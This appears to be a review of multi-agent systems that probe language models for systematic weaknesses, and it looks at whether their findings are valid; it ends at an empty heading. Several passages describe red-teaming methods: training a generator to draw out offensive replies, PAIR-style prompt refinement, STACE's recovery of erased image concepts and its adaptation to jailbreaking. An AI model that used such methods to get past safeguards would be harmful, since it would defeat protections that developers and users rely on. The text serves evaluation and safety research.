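# Multi-agent systems that search language models for systematic weaknesses, and how to tell whether their findings are real

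## What these systems do and what a reported weakness claims

Large language models produce text in reply to text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files and running commands, and continue based on the results. Since 2024 several research groups have used agents to find where another model fails. The agents write test questions or tasks, run the model on them, study its errors and write further tests, some similar to the last one it failed and some very different. They produce a list of weaknesses in plain language, each supported by failed tests. A developer can use the list to decide what to repair, and a customer can use it to decide which tasks not to give the model. The list still needs checking, because language models wrote the tests and usually marked them too.

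*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what such a system might find. An agent computes a total and then stops without saving the report that its instructions require. Suppose an agent does this often. Each such task counts as a failure, just as it would if the agent could not add or if it had tried to save the file and failed. Better arithmetic would help only if the agent could not add.

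### Why benchmark scores hide the problem

Researchers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed method of marking. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *AutoDetect* that benchmarks are built to rank many models, so the questions aren't adapted to how any one model answers. If ten tasks in a benchmark of two hundred require a saved file, an agent that never saves one loses five percentage points, but its overall score doesn't show that those losses share a cause. Real scores can hide weaknesses in the same way. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke down the results of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the mathematics benchmark MATH by type of problem. The model solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements and 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

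Benchmarks also become outdated. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ProbeLLM* that a model's errors change as the model develops, while the benchmark's questions stay the same.

A fixed benchmark can still be used to find weaknesses, and Zeng and colleagues got their figures from one. In their method, a language model labels each question with the ability it requires, a clustering program arranges the labels into a tree from broad abilities to narrow ones, and a statistical test identifies the branches where accuracy falls significantly below a threshold. The user sets the threshold because weakness is relative, and a higher threshold means more of the tree counts as weak. But the method cannot find a weakness that no question in the benchmark touches. It also cannot write a new question to check a suspicion, which is what one would most want to do for the agent with the unsaved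 report.

### From hand-written tests to teams of agents

Software engineers have long tested programs one capability at a time, by checking outputs against inputs without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied that practice to language models with a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid with abilities, such as handling negation, as rows and types of test as columns. Some tests are simple sentences with a known answer. Others change an input in a way that should either leave the output the same or shift it in a known direction. One test used sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which a program that detects sentiment should not mark as negative. Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial services failed on all of these sentences, and Google's failed on 90.4%. BERT, a research model, failed on 84.8%, although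 its accuracy on a standard sentiment benchmark was 92.7%.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used a language model instead of people to write test questions for a chatbot. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to expose its faults.) The model wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model trained as a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. The researchers then trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew out. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose above 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The chatbot hadn't changed, so the higher rate reflected how well the question-writing model had learned to use one kind of question.

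Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, divided the work differently. GPT-3, a language model, proposed tests in batches, software sorted them by how badly the tested model did, and a person kept the valid ones as examples for the next batch. Experts found roughly five times as many failures per minute this way as with CheckList. In one batch, GPT-3 proposed that a sentiment program should not classify "I'm tired of being silenced" as negative. The sentence is negative, so the person ignored the test. A fully automatic system has no person to reject invalid tests, and much of the later engineering tries to make up for that.

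The next systems gave agents separate roles. In 2024, AutoDetect divided the work among an examiner, a questioner and an assessor. ProbeLLM added a tree search to choose the next test. ProbeAgent moved from questions to tasks in working computer environments and used further tasks to check whether a failure recurred.

### Failure cases and failure modes

The DeepMind system had most of the parts that later systems share. The *target model* is the model, or the agent built on it, being tested for weaknesses, which at DeepMind was the chatbot. The *finder* is the whole system that searches for those weaknesses. Its *generator* writes the tests, and its *judge*, a model or an ordinary program, decides whether the target's response is a failure. Many finders start from a *seed*, an existing question or task, and grade responses against a *reference answer*. Perez and colleagues had no reference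 answer because their classifier judged each reply directly. The *found failure rate* is the share of the finder's own tests that the target failed. It can't be taken as the failure rate in ordinary use, because it rose from 3.7% to over 40% on an unchanged chatbot.

A *failure case* is a single failed test. In the notation of *ProbeLLM*, the target f receives a question x and returns f(x). The judge V compares this with the reference answer y*(x) and returns 1 if it accepts the response. The question is a failure case when

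V(f(x), y*(x)) = 0.

The comparison requires a more elaborate setup for agents because many different sequences of actions can complete a task. Each test in *ProbeAgent* therefore has an environment, an instruction, a reference solution that shows the task can be done, and a checker that passes or fails the agent's run.

A *failure mode* is a recurring pattern of failures that share a condition and a kind of error. Huang and colleagues stress in *ProbeLLM* that a mode concerns how the model fails, not only what the question is about. Five failures on database tasks share a topic but may share nothing else. Failing to save a table after a data analysis and failing to save a summary after a database query are the same error on different topics, because in both cases the agent finishes the computation but never delivers the result. A run in which the agent tried to write the file but the write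 failed does not belong to this mode, although it looks identical from outside.

*ProbeAgent* makes this a formal requirement. It defines a failure mode as a description c with two sets of failures, R and B. The description must fit every failure in R and none of the similar-looking failures in B, so c(r) = 1 for every r in R and c(r) = 0 for every r in B. This usefully rules out descriptions so vague that they fit everything. But R may contain a single failure, so the definition does not guarantee that anything recurred. And because both sets contain only failures, a description can meet the requirement even if the agent succeeds at most tasks of the kind described.

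### One model in several roles

The agents in a multi-agent system are usually one model called several times with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes most current multi-agent systems, in any field, as homogeneous, meaning that every agent runs on the same underlying model and differs only in its prompt, its tools and its place in the sequence. The three roles in AutoDetect all ran on one version of GPT-4. In ProbeAgent, GPT-5.6-sol built the tests, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether two failures were alike.

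The same work on multi-agent workflows found that a single agent, playing the roles in turn within one conversation, could match such teams on benchmarks for coding, mathematics and question answering. It did not test weakness-finding, but the result still bears on how much weight to give agreement between a finder's agents. Separate roles do have some value. ProbeAgent's reviewer, for example, works in its own session and can only read the test, so it cannot patch what the builder wrote. But both roles share any misconception in the underlying model. When the generator supplies a wrong reference answer and the judge accepts it, both may be making the same mistake. The method has had this problem from the start. At DeepMind, the generator, the chatbot and the classifier were all versions of one model, Gopher, and Perez and colleagues warned that biases learned in training would limit both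 the generator and the classifier.

### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a finder reports that "after finishing a computation, the agent often fails to save the required file." Anyone who treats this as a weakness worth acting on accepts five claims.

1. The test was valid.
2. The target really failed it.
3. The failure recurs under the stated condition and is rarer outside it.
4. A different finder would also find it.
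5. It matters outside the test.

Any of them can be false when everything above it on the list is true.

A reported weakness is not valid if the fault lies in the test. For example, an agent may be told to save a report but not which folder the checker will search. If the agent saves it in a different folder, the finder records a missing file. Such defects are common in machine-written tasks. Over 1,451 rounds of test-building in *ProbeAgent*, the reviewing model rejected 638 candidates that had already passed the automatic trials, and in 255 rounds it flagged a checker that enforced an unstated requirement. Huang and colleagues then had 20 environments audited by hand, and six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format that the review had missed.

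Even when a test is sound, the record of a failure can be wrong. A judge that reads only the agent's closing message may miss a report the agent saved, or the software running the agent may crash one step before the save. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, sensibly does not treat a failed check by a judge as enough to establish an agent error. It left one run unclassified because the stored files conflicted with the judge's record.

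Suppose the agent did leave the report unsaved. Something peculiar to that task may have caused the failure, and the agent might save the next twenty reports. Researchers can check this by running *sibling tasks*, new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change everything else. ProbeAgent tested 119 explanations this way, and for 48 of them the behaviour did not recur in any sibling. Only 20 met the standard for a recurring behaviour, which required at least three siblings and recurrence in at least two-thirds of them.

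The third claim requires evidence that the failure depends on the suspected cause, as well as evidence that it recurs. If an agent also stops early on tasks that need only a message, it has a general habit of quitting early, and "fails to save files" is a poor description of the weakness. Sibling tasks cannot reveal this because they all keep the suspected cause, so the test requires comparable tasks without it. *APEX-Agents* (2026) offers a rough comparison, with 58 tasks that require a file and 422 that require only a message. The three best-performing agents scored lower on the file tasks, by 4.9%, 7.2% and 5.0%. This is consistent with difficulty delivering files, but equally consistent with the file tasks being harder in other ways.

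The fourth claim can fail because a generator may repeat the same patterns across its tasks. Suppose one always mentions the report in the opening line of a long instruction and never again. The agent fails on many sibling tasks from that generator, but saves the report every time when a second finder's tasks end with the request for it. Results can also differ between runs of the same finder. Cheng and colleagues ran AutoDetect three times on the same small Llama 2 model. On instruction-following tests, the failure rate it found stayed between 43.3% and 47.7%, but the particular problems varied.

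The unsaved report finding has some outside support. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has a category of agent failure called "Silent Deliverable", in which the agent treats the task as done though the required file does not exist. A separate category, "Plan Over Implementation", covers runs that end after the agent announces its next step but before it takes it. ProbeAgent's descriptions draw much the same distinction. However, the two sources are not fully independent, because ProbeAgent runs its tests on the Harbor framework, and similar categories are weaker evidence than two finders reporting the same fault in the same agent. A second finder's failure to report the fault would not refute the first finding, because the second finder may never have tested for it.

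Finally, the unsaved report might matter little even if every finder agreed about it. The agent's users may read the total off the screen and never open the file, or the product around the agent may check for the file and prompt again. The failure rate from the search can't show how much the weakness matters in use, because the finder went looking for tests that the agent would fail. Evidence has to come from tasks chosen for another reason. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which had AI agents carry out remote-work projects, found 35.7% of their deliverables incomplete and 17.6% with corrupted files, but "incomplete" there includes truncated videos and missing components as well as missing files. *EverydayBench* (2026) is closer to the example. Across 77 tasks of everyday digital work, it counted the times a model had found a needed point and then left it out of the delivered files, or put it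 where the user was unlikely to notice. The strongest models received 3.5 deductions for this per 100 components of the work, and the low-cost models received 7.3.

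## How the agents divide the work

A finder has to choose what to test, write the test, mark the response and decide what to try next. Designs since 2024 split these jobs among agents in different ways, and the split affects which mistakes a second agent can catch.

### AutoDetect's three roles

Cheng and colleagues modelled AutoDetect on a school examination. The user names a task, such as writing Python code, and describes it in a few sentences. An agent called the Examiner divides the task into categories, and each category into at most six narrow points to test. The system then takes the points one at a time:

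1. The Questioner writes five seed questions about the point.
2. The target model answers them. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to each question, compares the target's answer with it and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its instructions forbid a score above 3 for a wrong answer.
3. The Questioner reads earlier questions with their scores and writes a new one that should score below 3. The target answers, GPT-4 scores the answer, and the question joins the history. This step runs ten times.
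4. The Assessor reads the low-scoring cases, together with the list of points and the average score on each. It either declares the list complete or names a new suspected weakness.
5. The Examiner accepts the suggestion if it covers an important part of the task and differs enough from the existing points. An accepted point joins the queue and gets five seed questions of its own.

In step 3, the Questioner's prompt contains each earlier question, a one-line summary of what the question tests, and the score, but not the target's answer. The Questioner can therefore identify which questions the target does badly on, but not what went wrong. The Assessor interprets the failures. In one part of the instruction-following task, where the target has to act out a scenario, the Assessor proposed business, humorous and financial scenarios for a small Llama 2 model, and historical, poetic and satirical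 ones for GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues take the difference as a sign that AutoDetect finds each model's own weaknesses. They may be right, but the problems also varied between runs on the same model, so some of the difference could be chance. A label such as "satirical scenarios" also gives only a topic, without describing how the model fails.

Cheng and colleagues summarise each search with an identification success rate:

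identification success rate = responses scored below 4 ÷ all responses scored

This measure is the same as a found failure rate. Across ten models, the average rate over instruction following, mathematics and coding ranged from 21.5% for Llama 3 70B to 69.0% for Llama 2 7B. Single tasks varied more, from 10.2% for Llama 3 70B on instruction following to 88.8% for Llama 2 7B on mathematics. Newer models have long since replaced all ten, but one pattern in the figures is still useful. The ranking of the models closely matched their ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, with a correlation of 0.95. The rate seems mostly to reflect how good a model is in general, so anyone who wants to know what is wrong with a particular model has to read the failure cases.

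No agent in AutoDetect checks whether the Questioner's questions make sense, although the Examiner vets new topics and the search prompt specifies that questions should be solvable. Human auditors judged almost all of a sample of questions reasonable. But one of the failures that Cheng and colleagues show came from a request for a Python function that turns a set into a list while keeping the original order of its elements, even though Python sets have no order.

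### A scientist that collects tasks

AutoDetect needs a user to name the task, but *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) removes this requirement. A "scientist" model invents tasks of any kind for the target model, called the "subject". The system looks for surprising successes as well as failures.

The system keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, or generation, the scientist reads a selection from the archive and writes a new "task family" as a short Python program. The program holds the data for two related tasks, produces the instructions for the target, and scores the answer as 1 or 0. If a task has one right answer, the program can compare strings or numbers. To score a short story, it calls a GPT-4o judge.

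The scientist then sees how the target did on the draft program and can revise it in up to five rounds. The scientist is instructed to look for bugs, unclear wording and unintended ways to pass, and can also change the difficulty.

The new family then goes through a novelty filter. Software converts its description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together, and uses this to find the five nearest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares the new family with those five and classifies it as "interestingly new" or not. If it passes, it enters the archive.

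The target attempts each family five times, and the pass mark is 60%. The archive records a family as a capability if the target consistently solves it and as a "failure mode" if it consistently fails. Five attempts give some protection against a single unlucky answer. But they repeat the same tasks, so they can't show that the failure would recur on new ones, which makes Lu and colleagues' "failure mode" closer to a well-confirmed failure case.

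In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and target. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and kept 1,330 task families, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, from puzzles to reading legal texts. These categories appeared only at the end, whereas AutoDetect sets its first categories before it tests the target. The experiment cost $450, or about 10 cents per generation, which Lu and colleagues report as the cost per task created. Each family kept cost about 34 cents, and each failure found cost more, because the archive includes tasks that GPT-4o solved.

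In one failure that is easy to check by eye, GPT-4o was told to reverse the word order of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but did not replace "dog".

About a fifth of the proposals were still passing the filter after 5,000 generations, so the search was still adding tasks to the archive. The significance of this depends on the filter, because GPT-4o proposed the tasks, judged which were new and interesting, and was also the target. When judging a task, it could take into account whether the target had succeeded.

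### Agents with outside material

Both of these systems write tests from a language model's existing knowledge. Two later designs give some of the agents another source of information.

In *FACT-AUDIT* (2025), Lin, Deng and colleagues search for weaknesses in fact-checking. The target model reads a claim, sometimes with evidence or a simulated social-media thread, and must label it factual, non-factual or lacking enough information, and justify the label. The loop is close to AutoDetect's, and some of the prompts match almost word for word. An Appraiser combines the jobs of AutoDetect's Examiner and Assessor. An Inquirer writes ten starting questions for each kind of claim, an Evaluator scores the responses from 1 to 10, and a Prober uses the past results to write further questions. GPT-4o plays every role. One audit of roughly a thousand tests took about six hours and cost about $25.

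The new role is the Quality Inspector. When a question quotes evidence, the Inspector searches Wikipedia to see whether the evidence plausibly comes from there, then reviews the question and rewrites it if it falls short. This only partly addresses the gap in AutoDetect, because in the published algorithm the Inspector checks the Inquirer's starting questions but the Prober's questions go straight to the target. The Prober is instructed to make the target score badly, so its questions probably most need inspecting.

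The Prober's effect is also puzzling. In AutoDetect, the target's average score fell as the search went on, as expected if the questions were getting harder. In FACT-AUDIT, by contrast, the failure rate fell with more rounds of probing and then levelled off. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger set of tests gives a fuller picture and isolates the real weaknesses. A simpler reading is that the Prober's questions were easier for the target than the Inquirer's, in which case the extra agent added at most variety.

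Across the 13 models, the share of responses that scored 3 or below ranged from 12.0% for GPT-4o to 57.3% for Llama 2 13B. GPT-4o, which had the lowest share, also wrote and marked the tests. The Evaluator can fail a response whose verdict is correct. In one case, GPT-4o rightly accepted a claim that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day, but its justification converted 35 inches to 91 centimetres instead of 88.9. About three in ten of GPT-4o's recorded failures combined a correct verdict with a poor justification, and these would not count as weaknesses for a user who needs only verdicts.

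STACE, the finder in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026), departs further from AutoDetect. It tests whether image generators can still draw a concept, such as Superman or the style of Van Gogh, after developers have tried to remove it. STACE uses published research to form hypotheses about how to bring the concept back, then turns them into tests.

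An agent first summarises papers on the subject into short structured cards. For each test, a Query Generator retrieves the relevant cards and a Hypothesis Generator proposes a strategy. A Critic objects if the strategy merely restates a card, can't run as code or lacks detail, and the Hypothesis Generator revises it. After two rounds, a Code Synthesiser writes a program that carries out the strategy in ten variations, and repairs the program if it crashes. A model that can read images decides whether the concept appears in the results. Another agent summarises what happened to inform the next hypothesis, and the cycle runs ten times.

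Xue and colleagues supplied the first hypothesis from an earlier paper about different expressions for the same thing, such as "Disneyland mouse mascot" for Mickey Mouse. In tests on models from which a standard method had removed one of ten concepts, 51.1% of STACE's images showed the removed concept, compared with 45.9% for the best competing method. By a looser standard, which requires only one of a hypothesis's ten images to show the concept, 68% of hypotheses succeeded. Each success cost about 19 cents in model calls.

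STACE also uses different models for different jobs. One version of Grok proposes and another criticises, Gemini writes the code, a Qwen model judges the images, and versions of GPT-5 handle most of the rest. This makes STACE more likely than AutoDetect to challenge a misconception peculiar to one company's models, although the proposer and its Critic still come from the same family.

### Would one agent do as well?

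A team of agents usually makes more model calls than a single agent, which gives it more chances to find a failure. Measuring what the roles themselves add would require comparing the team with a single agent given the same number of model calls. None of the experiments described here on AutoDetect, Automated Capability Discovery, FACT-AUDIT or STACE makes that comparison, though they offer partial substitutes. Automated Capability Discovery is arguably close to a single agent, since one scientist plans, programs and revises.

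Cheng and colleagues compared AutoDetect with three other ways of producing questions. In Self-Instruct, a model writes new questions modelled on examples, with no feedback from the target. OPRO gives a model its earlier attempts with their scores and prompts it for better ones. PAIR, which other researchers designed to attack safety training, repeatedly refines a prompt until the target fails. The table gives the found failure rate for each method, apparently on Llama 2 7B. The number in brackets measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a lower number means more varied questions.

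| Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 20.4% (0.40) | 71.5% (0.66) | 38.7% (0.87) |
| OPRO | 72.9% (0.41) | 93.2% (0.48) | 95.1% (0.38) |
| PAIR | 62.3% (0.45) | 95.2% (0.62) | 83.3% (0.69) |
| AutoDetect | 56.8% (0.25) | 96.1% (0.42) | 92.4% (0.46) |

AutoDetect made the target fail most often only in mathematics, and by a narrow margin. Its advantage, Cheng and colleagues found, was that its questions covered the categories more evenly than those of OPRO and PAIR, which kept returning to the same few weaknesses. That is what one would hope for from an Examiner that works through a list of points. But the methods differ in many ways, and Cheng and colleagues did not test AutoDetect without the Examiner or without the Assessor, so a single agent with a checklist might spread its questions just as well.

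The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the search adds. The AutoDetect row counts only questions from the search, while the overall rates for the same model (43.3%, 88.8% and 74.8%) appear to include the seeds. With five seeds and ten searched questions per point, the failure rates on the seeds alone must have been about 16%, 74% and 40%, close to Self-Instruct's rates. So the Examiner's list of points did not produce harder questions than Self-Instruct. The rise came from showing the Questioner its past scores, and a single agent could also use its past scores this way.

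In FACT-AUDIT, Lin and colleagues replaced the Inquirer's starting questions with human-written ones from an existing dataset, and the failure rates of three target models each changed by less than one percentage point. They present this as evidence that the generated questions are fair. The result also suggests that a system doesn't need an agent to write the starting questions when a good dataset exists, at least for measuring the overall failure rate.

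Xue and colleagues tested STACE without its Critic, and 63% of its hypotheses succeeded, compared with 67%, 68% and 62% with one, two and three rounds of criticism. If each setting covered the same ten concepts with ten hypotheses apiece, the gain from two rounds is five hypotheses in a hundred, which could easily be chance. More criticism also meant more model calls, and Xue and colleagues did not give the version without a Critic extra calls to compensate.

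The result was clearer when STACE was adapted to jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden. The Hypothesis Generator alone succeeded in 5.6% of attempts, averaged over three target models and three kinds of content. Adding the research papers raised this to 6.9%, and adding the Critic as well raised it to 19.3%. The Critic, or the extra computation that came with it, seems to have helped a good deal. Yet AutoDetect, which has no critic, averaged 27.1% in the same trial. STACE succeeded at least once in all nine combinations of model and content, and AutoDetect did so in seven.

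*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes the equal-budget comparison for teams that solve problems. It compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, and allows both sides the same amount of written reasoning. In tests with models from three families, the single agent matched or beat the teams, which agrees with the earlier work on multi-agent workflows. The exception was when the single agent could no longer make good use of its context, the text it has to read before it answers. That could matter for a finder, whose history may run to thousands of tests. But AutoDetect and Automated Capability Discovery show the writing agent only a few past tests, and a single agent could work from the same short selection.

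Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested the effect of assigning roles within a team. Each team had a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all running on the same model, and worked on competition mathematics and science problems. They compared these teams with teams whose three agents all got the same general prompt, keeping the number of agents and the call budget the same. Removing the roles did not lower the accuracy of the first answer a team submitted. It helped teams recover from mistakes, because the Reviewer often refused to submit an answer, and a team that didn't submit got no feedback. When they kept the role instructions but forced the team to submit in every cycle, the share of wrong first answers that the team later corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3% with one model.

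A finder has a similar source of feedback in the target's response. STACE's Critic delays untested hypotheses, and when a trial costs a few cents, it may be better to run the test. This argument for skipping review is much weaker for an agent that checks whether a test is valid. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the evaluator knew the right answer, so submitting a bad answer did little harm. An invalid test does more harm to a finder because it can enter the results as a false weakness. A finder that skipped a review like ProbeAgent's to save calls would report more failures, with less reason to believe they were real.

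*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, argues that teams of agents are easiest to defend when their members have different permissions, models or sources of information. AutoDetect's three roles look weak by that standard, because they are one model with three prompts. FACT-AUDIT's Inspector can consult Wikipedia, and STACE uses models from several companies. Huang and colleagues separated ProbeAgent's agents by permission. Its reviewer must report evidence for a defect and send the test back to the builder. FACT-AUDIT's Inspector instead rewrites a faulty question itself, and no other agent checks the new version.

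Even this argument has not been tested directly. A direct test would give one agent the same model, number of calls, judge and validity checks as the team, and count the distinct weaknesses each side finds that recur on sibling tasks. Counting failed tests instead would favour whichever side found one hard question and kept rewording it. An audit like FACT-AUDIT's costs about $25, so money is not much of an obstacle.

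## How the search chooses the next test

A finder can run only a limited number of tests, whether it uses one agent or several. It can use the next test on a question close to one the target has already failed, which may show that the failure recurs, or on a subject it hasn't tried, which may reveal a different weakness. If it always stays near its last failure, it could end up with a hundred versions of the unsaved report, but if it always moves on, it would collect single failures without learning which of them recur.

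AutoDetect mostly fixes this split in advance. It searches for ten questions on each point on the Examiner's list, even if the target answers them all well. ProbeLLM adjusts the split as results come in.

### ProbeLLM's two trees

Huang and colleagues based ProbeLLM on Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Such a program can't examine every way a game might continue, so it builds a tree of positions and looks further along the moves that have done well in trials. In ProbeLLM, each node holds a question the target has already answered, the reference answer, the target's response and the judge's verdict. New questions written from a node become its children.

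ProbeLLM keeps two of these trees. In the Macro tree, the generator has to change the subject. Software periodically groups the questions tried so far by similarity and picks a typical one from each group, and the generator must avoid the subjects of those questions. In the Micro tree, the generator keeps the subject and changes details such as names or quantities. Given a question about the boiling point of water on a mountain, the generator might write about contract law in the Macro tree and about a higher mountain in the Micro tree.

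The search starts from known failures. ProbeLLM runs the target on an existing benchmark until it has collected a set number of failed questions, and puts each of them in both trees. It then repeats the following round, which Huang and colleagues call a simulation:

1. Software chooses the Macro or the Micro tree, using the selection rule explained below.
2. It applies the same rule to move down the chosen tree, from parent to child, until it reaches a node with room for another child.
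3. The generator writes a new question from that node and works out the reference answer. It can search the web and run Python code. If its code crashes, it sees the error message and gets up to three more attempts, after which the software drops the question without counting it against the budget.
4. The target answers, and the judge compares the response with the reference answer.
5. The software updates its records, a step called backup. It adds one visit to every node on the path it took, and also one failure if the target failed.

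The selection rule uses these records. For a node v, N(v) is the number of visits and E(v) is the number of those visits that ended in a failure. If u is the parent of v, then

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

The first term is the failure rate of the tests that the search has written after passing through v. The second is a bonus that is larger the less often the search has visited v relative to its parent, and β sets the weight of this bonus. The software picks the child with the highest score.

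Suppose β is 1 and a parent has 12 visits. One of its children, a question about dates, has led to 6 failures in 10 visits. Another, a question about units of measurement, has led to no failures in 2 visits.

- Dates: 0.6 + √(2.485/10) ≈ 1.10
- Units: 0 + √(2.485/2) ≈ 1.11

The search tries the units question next, although it has never led to a failure, because two visits are weak evidence that it never will. If the target passes that test too, the score for units drops to 0.92 and the search goes back to dates. The choice was close, and with any β below about 0.97 the search would have chosen dates. The formula counts a child with no visits as having one, so a new child would have scored 1.58 and been tried before both.

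The rule counts all failures, whereas Huang and colleagues' stated goal credits each failure mode only up to a cap. With a cap of five, 40 failures of one kind score 5 points, while five failures of each of four kinds score 20. The search can't use this score to choose its next test, because ProbeLLM sorts failures into modes only after the search has ended. Until then, the fortieth version of a known failure raises a node's score as much as the first failure of a new kind. Variety has to come from the bonus and from Macro's instruction to change the subject, and Macro gets extra tests only if its new subjects produce failures.

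Huang and colleagues also argue mathematically that, as the number of tests grows, the search's failure rate approaches that of the best branch. This guarantee is of little use with as few tests as they run. It relies on a known limit on how often such a rule picks an inferior branch. After n visits, the limit is 8 ln n/Δ² + 1 + π²/3, where Δ is the difference between the failure rates of that branch and the best one. For 100 visits and a difference of 50 percentage points, the limit is about 152 wrong picks, more than the number of tests.

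### What ProbeLLM found and what it cost

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 target models, with GPT-5.2 as the generator. They started from five benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, language understanding, short Python programs, common sense and popular misconceptions, and ran 100 simulations per benchmark, so each model faced 500 tests. Failure rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on tests that started from the language benchmark to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on those that started from the Python benchmark. Human auditors checked a sample of the reference answers and judged about 94% correct. A test cost between 5 and 10 cents on average, so 500 tests cost less than $50.

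The share of tests given to Macro varied from 27% to 82%, with no consistent relation to the failure rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that adapting the split matters more than any particular ratio. But the same result would appear if the split made little difference. Testing this would require a version of ProbeLLM that has the same generator and tools but picks its nodes at random, and their experiments don't include one.

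Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target and GPT-5.2 as the generator for both. ProbeLLM's failure rates on the five benchmarks ranged from 71% to 90%, and AutoDetect's from 38% to 67%. However, they used their own, much simpler reimplementation of AutoDetect. It ran for at most three rounds and wrote three questions per topic, whereas the original wrote ten per point and showed the Questioner its earlier scores. It also started from ordinary benchmark questions, while ProbeLLM started from questions the target had already failed and could use web search and Python. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, and Huang and colleagues offer the comparison only as a point of reference.

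### Following errors through an encyclopedia

Some finders choose tests from existing material. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) searches a copy of Wikipedia with 28.8 million paragraphs for facts that a model gets wrong. Its method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), assumes that a model which errs on one paragraph will probably err on similar ones.

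SEA starts with 40 paragraphs drawn from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes and rephrases multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, giving 25 per paragraph. If the target gets more than half of them wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". Software then retrieves the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error and draws the next 40 at random from everything it has retrieved. It also tracks which paragraphs descend from each source error, and SEA stops searching from a source error when the target's average error rate on them is below 50%.

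Song and colleagues compared SEA's choice of paragraphs with random choice on four models, a comparison that ProbeLLM lacks. With random choice, the overall error rate barely rose over 20 steps, while under SEA it climbed steeply and then levelled off. A version that kept SEA's retrieval but never dropped a source error fell behind the full method after a few steps. So using past errors to choose the next test finds more errors than choosing at random, at least for factual knowledge.

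It is also cheap, costing about $41 for the 20,000 questions used to search for GPT-4o's errors, or a fifth of a cent per question. ProbeLLM's questions cost at least twenty times as much, partly because its generator has to find or compute each answer, whereas SEA takes the answer from the paragraph.

Song and colleagues also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery on the same budget, averaged over seven models. This ratio is weak evidence about which method is better at finding distinct weaknesses. Automated Capability Discovery also collects successes and filters out near-repeats, whereas SEA looks for material that resembles earlier errors, so ten neighbouring paragraphs about the same obscure war can count as ten errors.

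SEA's results also depend on where it starts, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the early paragraphs exposes an error near a weak area, the search may never reach that area. SEA compares paragraphs by subject rather than by why the model fails on them. The model may fail on two paragraphs about the same war for different reasons, while a general difficulty with putting events in order could affect paragraphs that have nothing else in common.

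### Searching for uncertainty

A finder can also pick the test whose result it is least able to predict. The ACE system in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) does roughly this. A language model, o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations. It then wrote 8,529 problems with solutions, about 109 per capability, and checked its own solutions. People reviewed a sample of 180 and found one wrong solution among the 159 that o4-mini had accepted, but they also noticed that many problems for the same capability were similar.

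ACE places the capabilities on a two-dimensional map, with similar descriptions close together. After measuring the target's score on a few of them, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at every other point on the map and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is low near capabilities that ACE has measured and high far from them. Under one selection rule, ACE next measures the capability with the most uncertain prediction. Under another, it measures the capability that would most reduce the average uncertainty over the whole map. Afkanpour and colleagues tried both rules on o3-mini's scores. Prediction error fell at a similar pace under both, but uncertainty fell faster under the second.

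This avoids spending most of the budget on a weakness the finder has already established. If the target has failed 50 algebra problems out of 60, a rule like ProbeLLM's may keep returning to algebra, while ACE would probably measure something else. But ACE assumes that a model does about equally well on similar capabilities, so that scores change smoothly across the map, and this makes narrow weaknesses easy to miss. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in a simple problem about juggling balls and found that 82% of GPT-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In one, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12, when it is 24. On a map of capabilities, a model like this would score well on fractions overall, which would hide the weakness.

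*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the difficulty of its questions to the target model. It gives more points for correct answers to harder questions, and uses the average score so far to choose whether the next questions are easy, medium or hard. This helps locate the limit of what a model knows. It also moves failure rates away from 0% and 100%, because stronger models get harder questions.

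### Why the found failure rate is not a prevalence

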